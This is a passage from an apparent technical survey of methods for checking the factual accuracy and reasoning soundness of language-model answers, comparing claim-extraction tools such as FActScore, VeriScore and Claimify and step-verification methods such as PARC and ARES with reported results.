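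Their final version, which uses the open model Olmo to split the text and Gemma to check the claims, scored GPT-4 at 50.1%. Min and colleagues' two automatic versions had scored it at 73.1% and 59.9% on the same biographies. The three scorers still rank ten models almost identically, with correlations above 0.99. The only difference is that one scorer swaps the top two, GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Automatic scores are therefore much better for ranking models that differ widely than for estimating how much of an answer is correct.

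*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only verifiable claims, defined as descriptions of a single event or state with all the details needed to identify it. FActScore, by contrast, assumes that every statement can be checked, which is reasonable for biographies but not for advice, opinions or fiction. VeriScore's extractor also reads neighbouring sentences to fill in names. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google search query, and a model compares the claim with up to ten short result snippets.

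Three raters compared VeriScore's claims with those of SAFE, the web-searching system, on 120 texts and preferred VeriScore's in 93% of their judgements. SAFE's claims included "3.2 is a number" and "I am 1000% better". Song and colleagues had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money, and that check might have removed some of these claims.

To test the verdicts, three annotators labelled 320 claims using the search results. They all agreed on 82% of the 50 claims that all three labelled. The team then trained an open checker, which reached an F1 of 0.841 against the human labels. VeriScore is still used; *Only Say What You Know* (2026), for instance, runs it with GPT-5. The section on training covers a 2026 audit of VeriScore.

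Snippets are often too short to settle a claim. *FaStfact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with whole web pages, which averaged about 7,000 words compared with 24 for a snippet, and gave the checker the most relevant excerpts. It also extracted claims from longer chunks of the answer (see the next section). To save searches, the extracting model gave a first verdict from its own knowledge. The system accepted this verdict only if it was definite and the model assigned it a high enough probability; otherwise it searched the web.

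Wan and colleagues had people label 400 answers from five test collections. Their measure combined factual precision with a penalty for finding too many or too few supported claims. On this measure, FaStfact's average score was 0.780, close to the annotators' 0.792, while VeriScore's was 0.899 and SAFE's was 0.960. FaStfact also processed about a quarter as much text as VeriScore. The comparison may favour FaStfact, because the annotators seem to have started from its claim lists. The published counts show how many of its claims they kept, revised and removed, and how many they added.

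FaStfact's average score is again close to the annotators' because its errors cancel out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 against the annotators' 0.522) and answers from a collection of open-ended questions and essays too low (0.774 against 0.889). It chose exactly the same label as the annotators for 85.3% of claims overall but only 68.7% of those in biographies. Agreement on biographies rises to 87.5% if the different labels for unsupported claims are counted as one. The biography scores may be too high because FaStfact first checks claims against the model's own knowledge, and the FActScore prompts include many obscure people.

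A narrower task is to check an answer against a document that the user supplies. For this, Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built HallDetect, which can run on an ordinary gaming graphics card. A language model extracts the claims, and a much smaller entailment model compares each one with 31 overlapping excerpts, ranging from the whole document to a sixteenth of it. A claim's score is:

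score = (highest probability that any excerpt entails the claim) − (highest probability that any excerpt contradicts it)

If one excerpt entails a claim with probability 0.9 and another contradicts it with probability 0.2, the claim scores 0.7. HallDetect combines the scores with a geometric mean, which gives low scores extra influence. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole answer.

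On news summaries that people had labelled as faithful or unfaithful to their source, HallDetect found between 96% and 100% of the unfaithful ones, depending on the model that extracted the claims. Between 36% and 42% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. The same entailment model, applied to each summary as a whole, found only 52% of the unfaithful ones, but 17% of the summaries it flagged were faithful. Splitting the summaries into claims probably helped to find errors, but HallDetect also used shorter excerpts, and the test doesn't separate the two effects.

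Some false alarms are inevitable when one failed claim is enough to flag an entire answer, because small error rates on single claims add up. False alarms were a bigger problem with summaries of dialogue, where nearly four in five flags were wrong even in HallDetect's best result. The human labels covered only whole answers, so the tests don't show how often HallDetect flags the right claim.

### Claims that labels do not settle

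Min and colleagues searched the wider web for 30 of ChatGPT's claims about obscure people that Wikipedia did not support, and found that three were true. One concerned a memoir by the campaigner Hibo Wardere, which Google Books lists but Wikipedia did not mention. Still, the absence of a mention can be evidence that a claim is false. Annotators rejected the claim that Julia Faye was in the 1934 film *Cleopatra* because neither her page nor the film's mentioned the other. That inference is reasonable for a well-documented film career, but weaker for something like private donations to charity.

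Missing evidence was much more common in Song and colleagues' open-web test. Annotators found support for 55% of the 320 claims and contradicting evidence for only 2.8%, while about 42% were inconclusive. VeriScore counts the last two groups together as "unsupported", so the search results contradicted only about one in sixteen of the unsupported claims. For example, the automatic checker could not support the claim that Japanese people knew tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which began in 1868. The search results never mentioned the period and the stuffed tigers together.

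The missing evidence is often for a connection between two facts. Song and colleagues give the example of a claim that Chuck Norris's 1968 championship victory "solidified" his reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. A search can confirm both the victory and the reputation without showing that one strengthened the other.

Sources also conflict. Wikipedia gave both 2008 and 2009 as the year Tim Fischer became Australia's ambassador to the Holy See, and the two annotators chose different labels for a claim that gave 2009. Such conflicts accounted for only 5% of the disagreements that Min and colleagues analysed and 2.2% of Song and colleagues' claims. Both teams mostly checked uncontroversial subjects, and Min and colleagues warn that FActScore does not suit debatable questions or sources that often conflict.

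Opinions caused more trouble, accounting for 21% of the annotators' disagreements. One disagreement was over whether the actor Chadwick Boseman "became an African American pioneer". Wikipedia quotes a journalist who called him one, which supports the claim that someone said so but not necessarily the claim itself. FActScore has to give such statements a verdict, while VeriScore is designed to leave them out. An answer full of doubtful opinions can therefore still get a high VeriScore for its remaining claims.

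Vague wording makes it hard to decide what a claim means. Boseman was not known as a producer but had produced one music video, and annotators disagreed on whether he "was a producer". Other disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim, or whether the text implied something it did not state. Altogether, Min and colleagues attribute about 70% of the disagreements to claims that were open to debate. Another 21% were annotator mistakes, which a second look could correct.

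As checkers improve, disagreement with a human label stops being good evidence that the checker is wrong. OpenAI tested a web-browsing grader on prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, and people agreed with its verdicts on only 75% of claims. OpenAI staff examined the disagreements and concluded that the grader tended to find real errors that people had missed. The system card does not report how many disagreements they examined or how often the grader was right, and OpenAI was judging its own tool.

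## Experiments that change how the text is split

The same answer can yield five claims or fifteen, depending on the instructions given to the splitting model. In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) measured the effect of these instructions by keeping the texts and checkers fixed and changing only the splitting. They tested three sets of instructions and compared the results with checking the unsplit text. FActScore's instructions are meant to produce the smallest possible facts, and VeriScore's to produce facts that a search can verify. The third set comes from WiCE, a collection of claims from Wikipedia. After a search for evidence, a checker scored each claim between 0 and 1. The system accepted the whole text if the harmonic mean of these scores, an average that gives low values extra weight, was above 0.5.

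The table shows results for two of the four collections. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on supported texts and the accuracy on unsupported ones, so guessing scores about 50. The Wikipedia claims are about half as long as the ChatGPT answers. Of the three checkers, AlignScore is the weakest and GPT-4o mini is the strongest.

| Checker and texts | No splitting | VeriScore | WiCE | FActScore |
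|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore, Wikipedia claims | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| MiniCheck, Wikipedia claims | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| MiniCheck, ChatGPT answers | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o mini, ChatGPT answers | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that splitting tends to help weak checkers and long texts, and to hurt strong checkers and short texts. The losses in the table are clearer than the gains. Splitting lowered MiniCheck's scores on the Wikipedia claims by three to nine points, while no gain exceeds about two points. MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers rose from 48 to 68 with FActScore's instructions, but mainly because the checker accepted answers more readily. F1 here measures how well the checker finds supported answers, and balanced accuracy fell slightly.

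They also varied the length of the texts directly. When they cut the ChatGPT answers into shorter pieces, splitting each piece again lowered MiniCheck's balanced accuracy by one to three points. When they joined each Wikipedia claim to the sentences before it, splitting the longer text raised accuracy by up to one point. The second test is weaker because each longer text kept the label of its original claim, whether or not the evidence supported the added sentences.

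### Easier claims, more noise

Hu and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. A short claim is easier to check than a long text, but each extra claim brings another search that can go wrong, and the splitting itself can introduce mistakes. In their model:

accuracy without splitting = A(whole text) × (1 − e)

accuracy with splitting = A(short claim) × (1 − D) × (1 − R)

A is the checker's accuracy on a text of that complexity, e is the error from a single search, D is the error from splitting, and R is the combined error from all the searches. As an invented example, suppose that e is 5% and that D and R together remove 15% of the accuracy. Splitting the text then improves a weak checker that is right about 60% of whole texts and 80% of short claims from 57% to 68%. A strong checker that is right about 88% and 92% drops from about 84% to 78%, because it is only slightly more accurate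 on short claims. Hu and colleagues did not measure D and R, so the model explains the direction of the results but cannot predict the point at which splitting stops helping a new system.

They did examine how splitting goes wrong, by reading cases in which the checker was right about the unsplit text and wrong after the split. They found four kinds of error:

- lost context, including the logical links between claims;
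- vague wording, such as "the research" with no indication of which research;
- splitting so fine that claims repeat each other;
- changes to the original meaning.

FActScore's instructions produced far more needless splitting, while VeriScore's more often lost context.

These errors can be repaired by describing them to the model that made the split and having it try again. With FActScore's instructions, this raised GPT-4o mini's balanced accuracy on the ChatGPT answers from 57.9 to 67.0. That is slightly better than the 65.3 it achieved without splitting, so most of the loss in this case came from bad splits rather than from splitting itself.

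### One sentence, three splits

A claim should be atomic, so that a failed check points to a single error. It should also be self-contained, so that the checker knows who and what it is about. These aims conflict because making a claim self-contained means adding information to it. *DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of a faulty biography of the film director Quentin Tarantino, which ends with the sentence "He was one of the most influential directors in 1930s cinema." Tarantino is influential, but he was not yet born in the 1930s.

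| Method | Resulting claims | Supported |
|---|---|---|
| Split only | He was a director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 2 of 3 |
| Split, then add context | Tarantino was an influential 1930s director; he worked in 1930s cinema as an influential director; he was highly influential in directing in the 1930s | 0 of 3 |
| Add context, then split | Tarantino is an American filmmaker; he was an influential director; he worked in 1930s cinema; he was highly influential in directing | 3 of 4 |

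The sentence contains one error, but its factual precision depends on whether and when context is added. Splitting alone gives 67% and leaves "he" unexplained. Adding context after splitting gives 0%, because it copies the error into every claim. Adding context first gives 75%, because it creates an extra true claim about Tarantino's profession. If the same thing happens in every sentence of the biography, the repeated claim raises the score.

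Molecular Facts, a method that Gunjal and Durrett proposed in 2024, tries to add only as much context as a claim needs. As Wanner and colleagues describe it, a language model first lists what is ambiguous in the claim, such as a name that several people share, and then rewrites the claim to remove the ambiguity. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the model has to settle every ambiguity and uses its own knowledge instead of the text to do so. A wrong guess then becomes part of the claim. In an example from Wanner and colleagues, a model prompted with Molecular Facts' criteria expanded "He began his wrestling career" by giving the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera another wrestler's real name, and the checker rejected the expanded claim.

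DnDScore gives the checker the atomic claim, the version with context and the source document, and has it judge only the atomic claim. The checker accepted the claim about Guerrera's career even though the accompanying version had the wrong name. It also accepted claims such as "She has appeared in several television series", which it had rejected before the context identified "she" as Susan Sarandon. Adding the context changed 17% of verdicts, almost always from false to true.

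Wanner and colleagues applied several combinations of splitting, context and checking to the biographies by 12 models that Min and colleagues had released. The average score ranged from 33.0% for atomic claims alone to 61.5% for DnDScore when the context was added before the split. Removing near-duplicate claims lowered the top score only to 59.2%, so repetition explains little of this range. The experiment shows how much the score depends on the method, but the evidence that DnDScore's verdicts are better consists of individual examples, so it remains unclear which percentage is closest to the truth.

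### Measuring the quality of a split

Claimify, Metropolitansky and Larson's extraction method, skips sentences whose ambiguity can't be resolved from context. Before splitting a sentence, a language model looks for words with an unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year", and for grammar that allows two readings. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" might mean that each company did both or that each did one. If the surrounding text says that one company builds solar panels and the other saves water on farms, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly. If readers would probably disagree, it extracts nothing, even from the sentence's clear parts. This happened to at most 5.4% of sentences with any of the three models tested. The method can still overlook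 missing information when no phrase is ambiguous, as in "The unemployment rate decreased in California", which doesn't specify a time period.

Metropolitansky and Larson judge a split in three ways. The first is whether the original text entails the claims. The second is *coverage*, which is whether the claims include the verifiable information in the text and leave out the rest. To measure it, a model breaks each sentence into pieces of information and marks which ones a fact-checker could verify. For example, a good split of "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" keeps both numbers and drops "iconic".

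The third is decontextualisation, which they test by searching for evidence for both the extracted claim and the fullest possible version of it. Missing context counts only when it affects the check, but this can happen even when both versions get the same verdict. Suppose an answer calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies, and the extracted claim is "Miller has been described as an architect". A search might find a page about John Miller, who designs buildings, and the claim would then get the right verdict from evidence about the wrong man.

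Measuring entailment alone would miss a large difference between VeriScore and Claimify. The original text entailed 99.2% of VeriScore's claims and 99.0% of Claimify's, but VeriScore left out 44% of the verifiable information, compared with 12% for Claimify. Removing Claimify's ambiguity stage lowered its coverage score from 83.7 to 75.9 but made no significant difference to decontextualisation.

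*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports even better extraction in a manual check of 410 claims, where almost all were faithful to the text and only 3.2% needed more context. At that rate, an answer with 30 claims has a 62% chance of containing at least one that needs more context, if these faults occur independently. The hardest steps come after extraction, and even when the claims are faithful, the search can return the wrong page or the checker can misread the right one.

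*FactLens* (Mitra, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) supplied the evidence for 733 complex claims, so that search quality would not affect the comparison. It automatically rated each split on qualities such as coverage, atomicity and invented content, and then used GPT-4o mini to check the resulting claims. Better splits generally went with better verdicts, although repetition made little difference. A complicated claim is probably harder both to split and to check, so this does not prove that better splits caused the better verdicts. The automatic ratings also agreed poorly with human ratings on whether a claim is self-contained, with a correlation of only 0.14, compared with as much as 0.61 for coverage.

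### When the "if" disappears

An extracted claim can be clear and grammatical but lack the condition that made it true. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an answer saying that the gold price could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE's extractor kept the fall and dropped the condition. This turned a statement about an unlikely situation into a forecast, which evidence about the actual gold market can contradict without contradicting the answer. Mitra and colleagues describe the opposite mistake, in which the condition becomes a claim of its own. For example, a model might extract the claim that growth has stayed the same from a sentence saying that sales will reach 30 million if growth stays the same.

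Claims extracted from answers to open questions often lose conditions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues had four annotators review 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from answers to 14 questions. They found 12.7% of the claims incomplete, four times the share in the manual check of 410 claims, although the two studies used different extractors and texts. About half of the incomplete claims lacked a condition, 38% contained something ambiguous, and 6% left out what something was being compared with. Replacing pronouns and completing names would therefore not have fixed most of these problems.

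VeriFact adds a repair stage to SAFE's extraction. Three language models check for incomplete claims and for missing links of time or cause, and another prompt rewrites or adds claims wherever any of the three reports a problem. Together the models found 89% of the incomplete claims that people had identified, but they also raised many false alarms. On answers chosen because they caused many such problems, the share of incomplete claims fell from 56.7% with SAFE to 22.5% with VeriFact. GPT-4o counted the incomplete claims in this test and was also one of VeriFact's three models, which could make the result look better than it is. But a version of VeriFact without GPT-4o reached 26.3%, so most of the improvement does not depend on using GPT-4o in both roles.

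Completing the incomplete claims by hand changed the verdict on 24.9% of them. Supported claims became much rarer and contradicted ones more common, so the shortened claims had made the answers look more accurate than they were. In Wanner and colleagues' biographies, by contrast, context almost always turned a false verdict into a true one. The effects probably differ because the claims were missing different kinds of information. Adding a name helps the checker find the right person, whereas adding a condition makes the claim more specific and adds details that the evidence can contradict, so a fixed correction to the score can't account for both.

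### Repairs from 2026

*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) tries to keep a claim's context while counting the parts of that context separately. Its example is the statement that France has a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. VeriScore keeps this as one claim, so a wrong year makes the whole claim unsupported. RefChecker splits it into three subject–relation–object triples, and the one stating the population omits the year and the exclusion.

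TriQua stores the population as a base triple and attaches the year and the exclusion as *qualifiers*. The search and the checker receive the triple and its qualifiers together, and the checker marks which part is wrong. The base triple counts as one *fact unit*, and so does each qualifier, so if only the year is wrong, the statement scores two out of three. TriQua also counts a repeated unit only once, which avoids the inflation in the third Tarantino split.

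On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were closer to the human scores than RefChecker's or VeriScore's with each of five language models, though usually by a small margin. With the largest Qwen model, the average error was 8.2 percentage points for TriQua, 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. TriQua's error rose to 9.2 when it scored each claim as a whole instead of counting the claim's parts separately, so the separate counting accounts for its advantage over VeriScore.

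The earlier finding about short claims still held with TriQua. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger also tested it on claims that came with evidence, so no search was needed. The same Qwen model, released in 2026, had an overall F1 of 86.2 when it checked the claims directly, 85.9 with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. A smaller Qwen model's F1 fell further with TriQua, from 87.6 to 83.5. Some of the loss occurred because rejecting one part of a claim was enough to reject the whole claim. This test favours direct checking, since splitting cannot improve the search when there is none.

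Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, studied a more rigid method that splits a claim into the slots who, what, when, where, why and how. A model looks for evidence for each slot, and a rule combines the results. On FEVER's short claims, this lowered the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 from 88.7% to 61.1%. Evidence can match the person, date and event separately without showing that the person did that thing on that date.

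Their repair, SIFT, keeps the passages found for each slot but then has the model check whether the evidence supports or contradicts the full claim, and changes the verdict if necessary. With SIFT, Gemma's accuracy on FEVER recovered to 78.7%. Across the ten combinations of model and dataset where the slots had lowered accuracy, SIFT recovered 53.2% of the loss. Ordinary atomic splitting avoided most of the loss and reached 93.3% with Gemma on FEVER, better than direct checking. Dey and Collomosse keep the slots because a later stage of their system uses them to find and classify errors.

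They also measured how often the passage cited for a "supported" verdict entails the claim. On one collection of claims with retrieved evidence, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 67.4% when it checked claims directly, but only 29.7% of its "supported" verdicts cited a passage that entailed the claim. With SIFT, accuracy fell to 53.8% and that share rose to 68.1%. An entailment model judged the passages, so the exact shares are uncertain, but the difference is large. Someone who has to defend a verdict might accept SIFT's lower accuracy, though anyone who wants only the verdict would prefer the direct check.

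### Whether a best size of claim exists

Hu and colleagues ran the most direct test of claim size. They built 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences from Bing Chat's answers and had GPT-4o split each into an exact number of claims. For longer texts, splitting into a few claims helped, but splitting further did harm. At every length, the best result came with no more claims than sentences. Min and colleagues counted 4.4 pieces of information per sentence, so splitting a five-sentence text into atomic claims would produce about 22, more than four times the number of sentences. However, Hu and colleagues tested only a single verdict on each whole text, and a checker that has to show a reader which date is wrong needs smaller claims.

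Sentences can also be too large to check as single units. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* reports that scoring claims generally detected errors better than scoring sentences. Its methods compare each claim with additional answers from the same model instead of searching for evidence, so they avoid one of the drawbacks in Hu and colleagues' trade-off.

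In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) looked for the best claim size for each checker. They merged atomic claims into larger ones with two, four, eight or sixteen pieces of information, and measured the checker's confidence, defined as the gap between the probabilities it gives to "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single pieces, an older Llama model about pairs, and a small T5 model about groups of four. The T5 result is weak evidence, because that model's confidence varied by only about 0.002 across all sizes.

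The team then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim again, rewarding it based on the resulting change in the checker's confidence. This *dynamic decomposition* raised average confidence by 0.07 on claims with two or four pieces. Accuracy rose by an average of 12 percentage points on claims from PerplexityAI, but the gain did not carry over to claims from ChatGPT. On ChatGPT's four-piece claims with retrieved evidence, accuracy was 65%, compared with 81% to 89% for the fixed methods.

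Lu and colleagues attribute the difference to a checker too weak for ChatGPT's harder claims. Another explanation is that the network made the checker accept more claims. Several fixed methods had identical accuracy on four-piece claims, 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for PerplexityAI, which suggests that they rejected everything. If so, accepting more claims would raise accuracy for PerplexityAI, where most claims were true, and lower it for ChatGPT, where most were false. Under either explanation, a checker's confidence doesn't reliably indicate the right claim size.

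No single size is best in all these experiments. A capable checker that has the evidence often does best when a short claim is left whole, while a long answer needs some splitting so the reader can find the error. Counting pieces of information also doesn't reveal the problem in the gold price example, where "The price could fall by half" is smaller than the original statement but no checker can judge the original from it. The smallest useful claim therefore keeps every condition its truth depends on, and its length will vary from sentence to sentence.

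## Testing whether each step follows from its premises

A search can show that a claim is supported, but not that it follows from the claims before it. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which ChatGPT is asked how much likelier a player is to roll a number above 3 on a die than to roll two even numbers in a row. The correct working is 50% − 25% = 25%. ChatGPT wrongly gave the two chances as 1/3 and 1/12, then subtracted to get 1/4. The subtraction follows from its premises, but the result is correct only because the two errors cancelled out.

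A step can also be true without following from its premises. In an example from *ReCEval* (Prasad, Saha and colleagues, 2023), a model reasons that gravity causes orbits, so gravity causes the Moon to orbit the Earth. The conclusion is true, but the model never established that the Moon orbits the Earth. To catch this, a checker has to find the claims a step relies on and decide whether they are enough to support it.

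### Early methods

In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) asked trained annotators to write out the reasoning behind 1,840 school science answers as trees of steps. Most steps combine two facts into a conclusion. The collection, EntailmentBank, contains 5,881 steps, and each tree took about 20 minutes to write. A language model trained on these trees built a perfect tree for 35% of the test questions when it was given exactly the facts it needed.

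The annotators used a looser standard than strict logic. A step counted as entailment if "a person would typically infer" its conclusion. For example, one step starts from the facts that an animal's shell is usually hard and that hard things can be used for protection, and concludes that the shell is usually hard for protection. Most people would accept that, although the two facts don't establish what the hardness is for.

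Later methods tried to score reasoning without a human-written tree. *ROSCOE* (Golovneva, Chen and colleagues, 2022) sorts reasoning errors into nine types, such as missing steps and bad arithmetic, and defines scores to detect them. Its logic scores check pairs of sentences for contradictions, so they miss a claim that doesn't follow but contradicts nothing, such as "The lights cut burglary" in the burglary answer. They also miss contradictions that involve three sentences. "Every key in the drawer is brass", "this key came from the drawer" and "this key is steel" can't all be true, but no two of them conflict.

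ReCEval divides each step of a reasoning chain into premises and a conclusion. It scores whether the premises entail the conclusion, whether the conclusion contradicts anything earlier, and whether the step is informative, meaning it makes the chain's final answer easier to predict. This last score uses the answer the chain reached, so a step towards a wrong answer can still count as informative. A chain's score on each measure is the score of its worst step.

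Prasad and colleagues tested these scores on EntailmentBank chains in which they had planted errors. For invented facts, the correlation between score and error was 0.89, compared with 0.62 for the best ROSCOE score. On model-written solutions to school mathematics problems, the correlation with people's ratings of overall quality was only 0.36, up from 0.28. The two sets of correlations measure different things, but they suggest that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones.

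Ling and colleagues instead changed how the model writes its reasoning. In their *Natural Program* format, the model first numbers the facts in the question, then begins each step with the numbers of the facts and earlier steps it uses. The checker receives each step in a separate request, with only the premises that step cites. This can expose a faulty citation even when the arithmetic is correct. In one solution, the model correctly subtracted 0.35 inches of rain from 0.81 but cited only the fact that contained the 0.35.

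The team tested ChatGPT as the checker on six sets of problems, with equal numbers of sound and faulty examples, so guessing would score 50%.

| What the checker saw | Sound reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning rejected | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole chain at once | 97% | 7% | 52% |
| One step with all earlier material | 66% | 48% | 57% |
| One step with its cited premises | 85% | 54% | 69% |

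ChatGPT approved almost everything when it was shown a whole chain of reasoning. Showing it only the premises each step cites helped, but only when the prompt also included a worked example of a check. Without one, the average score fell to 53%. The method also did no better than guessing on a task where each step depends on all the earlier ones, because no earlier step could be left out.

### Finding the premises afterwards

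Natural Program works only if the model writes in the required format. In *premise-augmented reasoning chains* (PARC), a method from Mukherjee and colleagues, the model writes an ordinary solution, and a language model then lists the premises of each step. Asking about each pair of steps separately would take 45 questions for a ten-step solution, and it was also less accurate. On correct solutions to school problems, 89% of the premises GPT-4o chose were right when it listed them step by step. That share fell to 75% when it was asked about pairs, often because it included the premises of a premise.

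The links turn the solution into a graph. A language model checks each step alone for calculation errors, and together with its premises for logical errors. Mukherjee and colleagues call both kinds *native errors* because the fault lies in the step itself. A program then follows the links from the faulty steps to find the inherited errors.

Suppose a solution has three steps: 12 boxes of 6 eggs hold 74 eggs, 64 remain after someone uses 10, and 12 boxes at £2 each cost £24. The 74 is a native error and the 64 is an inherited one. The £24 is correct because it doesn't depend on the number of eggs, but a checker that rejected everything after the first mistake would reject it too.

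To test the method, the team built PERL, a collection of 607 solutions to mathematics problems. Some were correct, some had natural errors, and some were correct until GPT-4o inserted an error. The collection has 764 steps with native errors and 741 with inherited ones, so a test that ignores inherited errors would miss about half the faulty steps. OpenAI's o1-preview model supplied the labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 examples and found problems with the premises in four and with the error labels in five.

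The larger models found most of the premises. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B recovered 96% to 98% of them, depending on the problem set, and GPT-4o recovered 90% to 94%. Recall matters more than precision here because a missing premise can make a sound step look unjustified, while an extra one only gives the checker more to read. Replacing the models' premises with the reference ones made little difference to error detection, so most of the remaining mistakes came from misjudging the steps.

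Mukherjee and colleagues report that checking steps against their premises improved error identification by 6 to 16 percentage points, but their detailed results range from a 5-point loss for the smallest Llama model on competition mathematics to a 17-point gain for Qwen 2.5 72B on school problems. The table gives the accuracy for each kind of step in school-problem solutions with naturally occurring errors.

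| Kind of step | Llama 70B, all earlier steps | Llama 70B, premises only | GPT-4o, all earlier steps | GPT-4o, premises only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 96.8% | 88.8% | 95.8% | 94.2% |
| Native error | 60.9% | 75.3% | 48.2% | 55.1% |
| Inherited error | 12.0% | 57.5% | 13.2% | 44.9% |

The largest gain was on inherited errors, which PARC finds with a program that follows the links between steps. With all the earlier steps in view, the model had to recognise these errors itself, so the gain doesn't show that the models became better at logic. The gain on native errors is better evidence that narrowing the context helps. However, the models also rejected more correct steps, and the smallest Llama model's accuracy on fully correct school solutions fell from 92% to 65%.

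### Deciding which step is at fault

Other researchers treat the steps after a mistake differently, which makes their scores hard to compare. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) discards every step after the first error, on the grounds that the correctness of those steps is undefined. *AudioProcessBench* (2026), a test collection for reasoning about sound recordings, labels later steps by how they use the error. If a model wrongly reports a dog bark, a later step that only repeats this counts as correct, but a step that uses the bark to choose an answer counts as the same type of error as the original.

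The first visible error may not be the first one made. In another of Ling and colleagues' examples, a child has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question asks how many pennies she has after receiving more. ChatGPT converted the quarters into 250 pennies, and every later step built on this misreading. The checker missed it because the arithmetic was correct. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) therefore also tests whether each block of reasoning can serve as a valid premise for the next. This could help expose a mistake that a later step contradicts, but in the pennies example the later steps are consistent with the mistake.

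Recent models also correct themselves as they write. A model may abandon a faulty line of reasoning, start again and reach a sound solution, but a rule that rejects any chain with a wrong step will still reject it. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) removes retracted steps from the graph, then judges only the remaining reasoning.

### Scoring a step when its premises are uncertain

PARC labels each step as right or wrong, so one wrong label can cause every step that depends on it to be mislabeled too. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces ARES (Autoregressive Reasoning Entailment Stability), which uses probabilities instead. It scores each step by how well the earlier claims support it, giving less weight to doubtful claims.

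The method starts with *base claims*, such as the facts in the question, each with a given probability *p*ᵢ of being sound. An entailment model E then takes a set of premises and a step, and returns a number between 0 and 1. Let αᵢ be 1 if claim *i* is in the set of premises and 0 if it isn't. The probability of a particular selection of base claims is:

Pr(α) = product over all base claims of *p*ᵢ^αᵢ × (1 − *p*ᵢ)^(1 − αᵢ)

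The paper misprints the last exponent as αᵢ, which would give an excluded claim a factor of 1 instead of 1 − *p*ᵢ. After the base claims, each new step joins the premises with a probability equal to its entailment score. The final score of step *k*, written τₖ, is its average entailment over all possible selections of earlier claims:

τₖ = sum over all α of E(claims selected by α, step *k*) × Pr(α)

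Suppose the two burglary counts and the installation date are certain, and a model reasons from them in three steps. The entailment scores below are invented.

1. Burglary fell by 25%. This follows from the counts, so E is 1 and the step always joins the premises.
2. The lights cut burglary. E is 0.3, so the step joins the premises 30% of the time.
3. More lights would cut burglary further. E is 0.8 if step 2 is among the premises and 0.1 if it isn't.

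The third step's score is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. A checker that assumed every earlier step was correct would give it 0.8. The score of 0.31 correctly indicates that the step is unreliable but, unlike PARC's labels, doesn't show whether the error is in step 3 or earlier.

The number of possible selections doubles with each uncertain claim, so ARES estimates the average by sampling. In each run, it decides at random which claims to keep, using their probabilities, and then averages the entailment scores over the runs. For a chain of *m* steps, the required number of runs is:

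N ≥ ln(2*m*/δ) ÷ (2ε²)

Here ε is the largest acceptable error in any step's score, and δ is the acceptable chance that at least one score misses by more. For ten steps with both set at 0.1, N is ln(200) ÷ 0.02, or 264.9, which rounds up to 265 runs. The formula combines a standard limit on the error of an average with the union bound, which extends that limit to all ten steps at once. The number of runs grows slowly with the number of steps, reaching 381 for 100 steps, but halving ε to 0.05 raises the number for ten steps to 1,060.

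This guarantee covers only the sampling error. If the entailment model scores a bad inference at 0.95, more runs will only make the estimate of that wrong figure more precise. The figures are also rough, because in the experiments a language model chose one of seven phrases and the program converted it to a number ("Very Likely" became 1.0 and "Likely" became 0.8).

Better models still have this problem. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compared models' proofs with their own judgements about which statements follow from which. Nearly 40% of the proofs by GPT-5.2, the most consistent model on this test, conflicted with its own judgements. One conflicting step is enough for the whole proof to count, so the share of individual judgements that conflict would be lower.

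### Long synthetic chains and ordinary solutions

ARES's best results come from ClaimTrees, a set of artificial puzzles with rules such as "from AZ, derive DG". The researchers delete one rule that the chain uses, which makes the step that relies on it and all later steps unsound. The table compares ARES with a method that accepts every earlier claim as a premise and one that judges the whole chain at once. All three use GPT-4o mini. The scores are macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for sound and unsound steps.

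| Test collection | ARES | All earlier claims as premises | Whole-chain judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClaimTrees | 90.3 | 49.1 | 62.8 |
| Recipes with a missing ingredient | 63.3 | 42.8 | 53.0 |
| DeltaBench (long model-written reasoning) | 70.8 | 69.9 | 38.1 |
| PRMBench (mathematics solutions, many altered to contain errors) | 64.0 | 59.6 | 64.3 |

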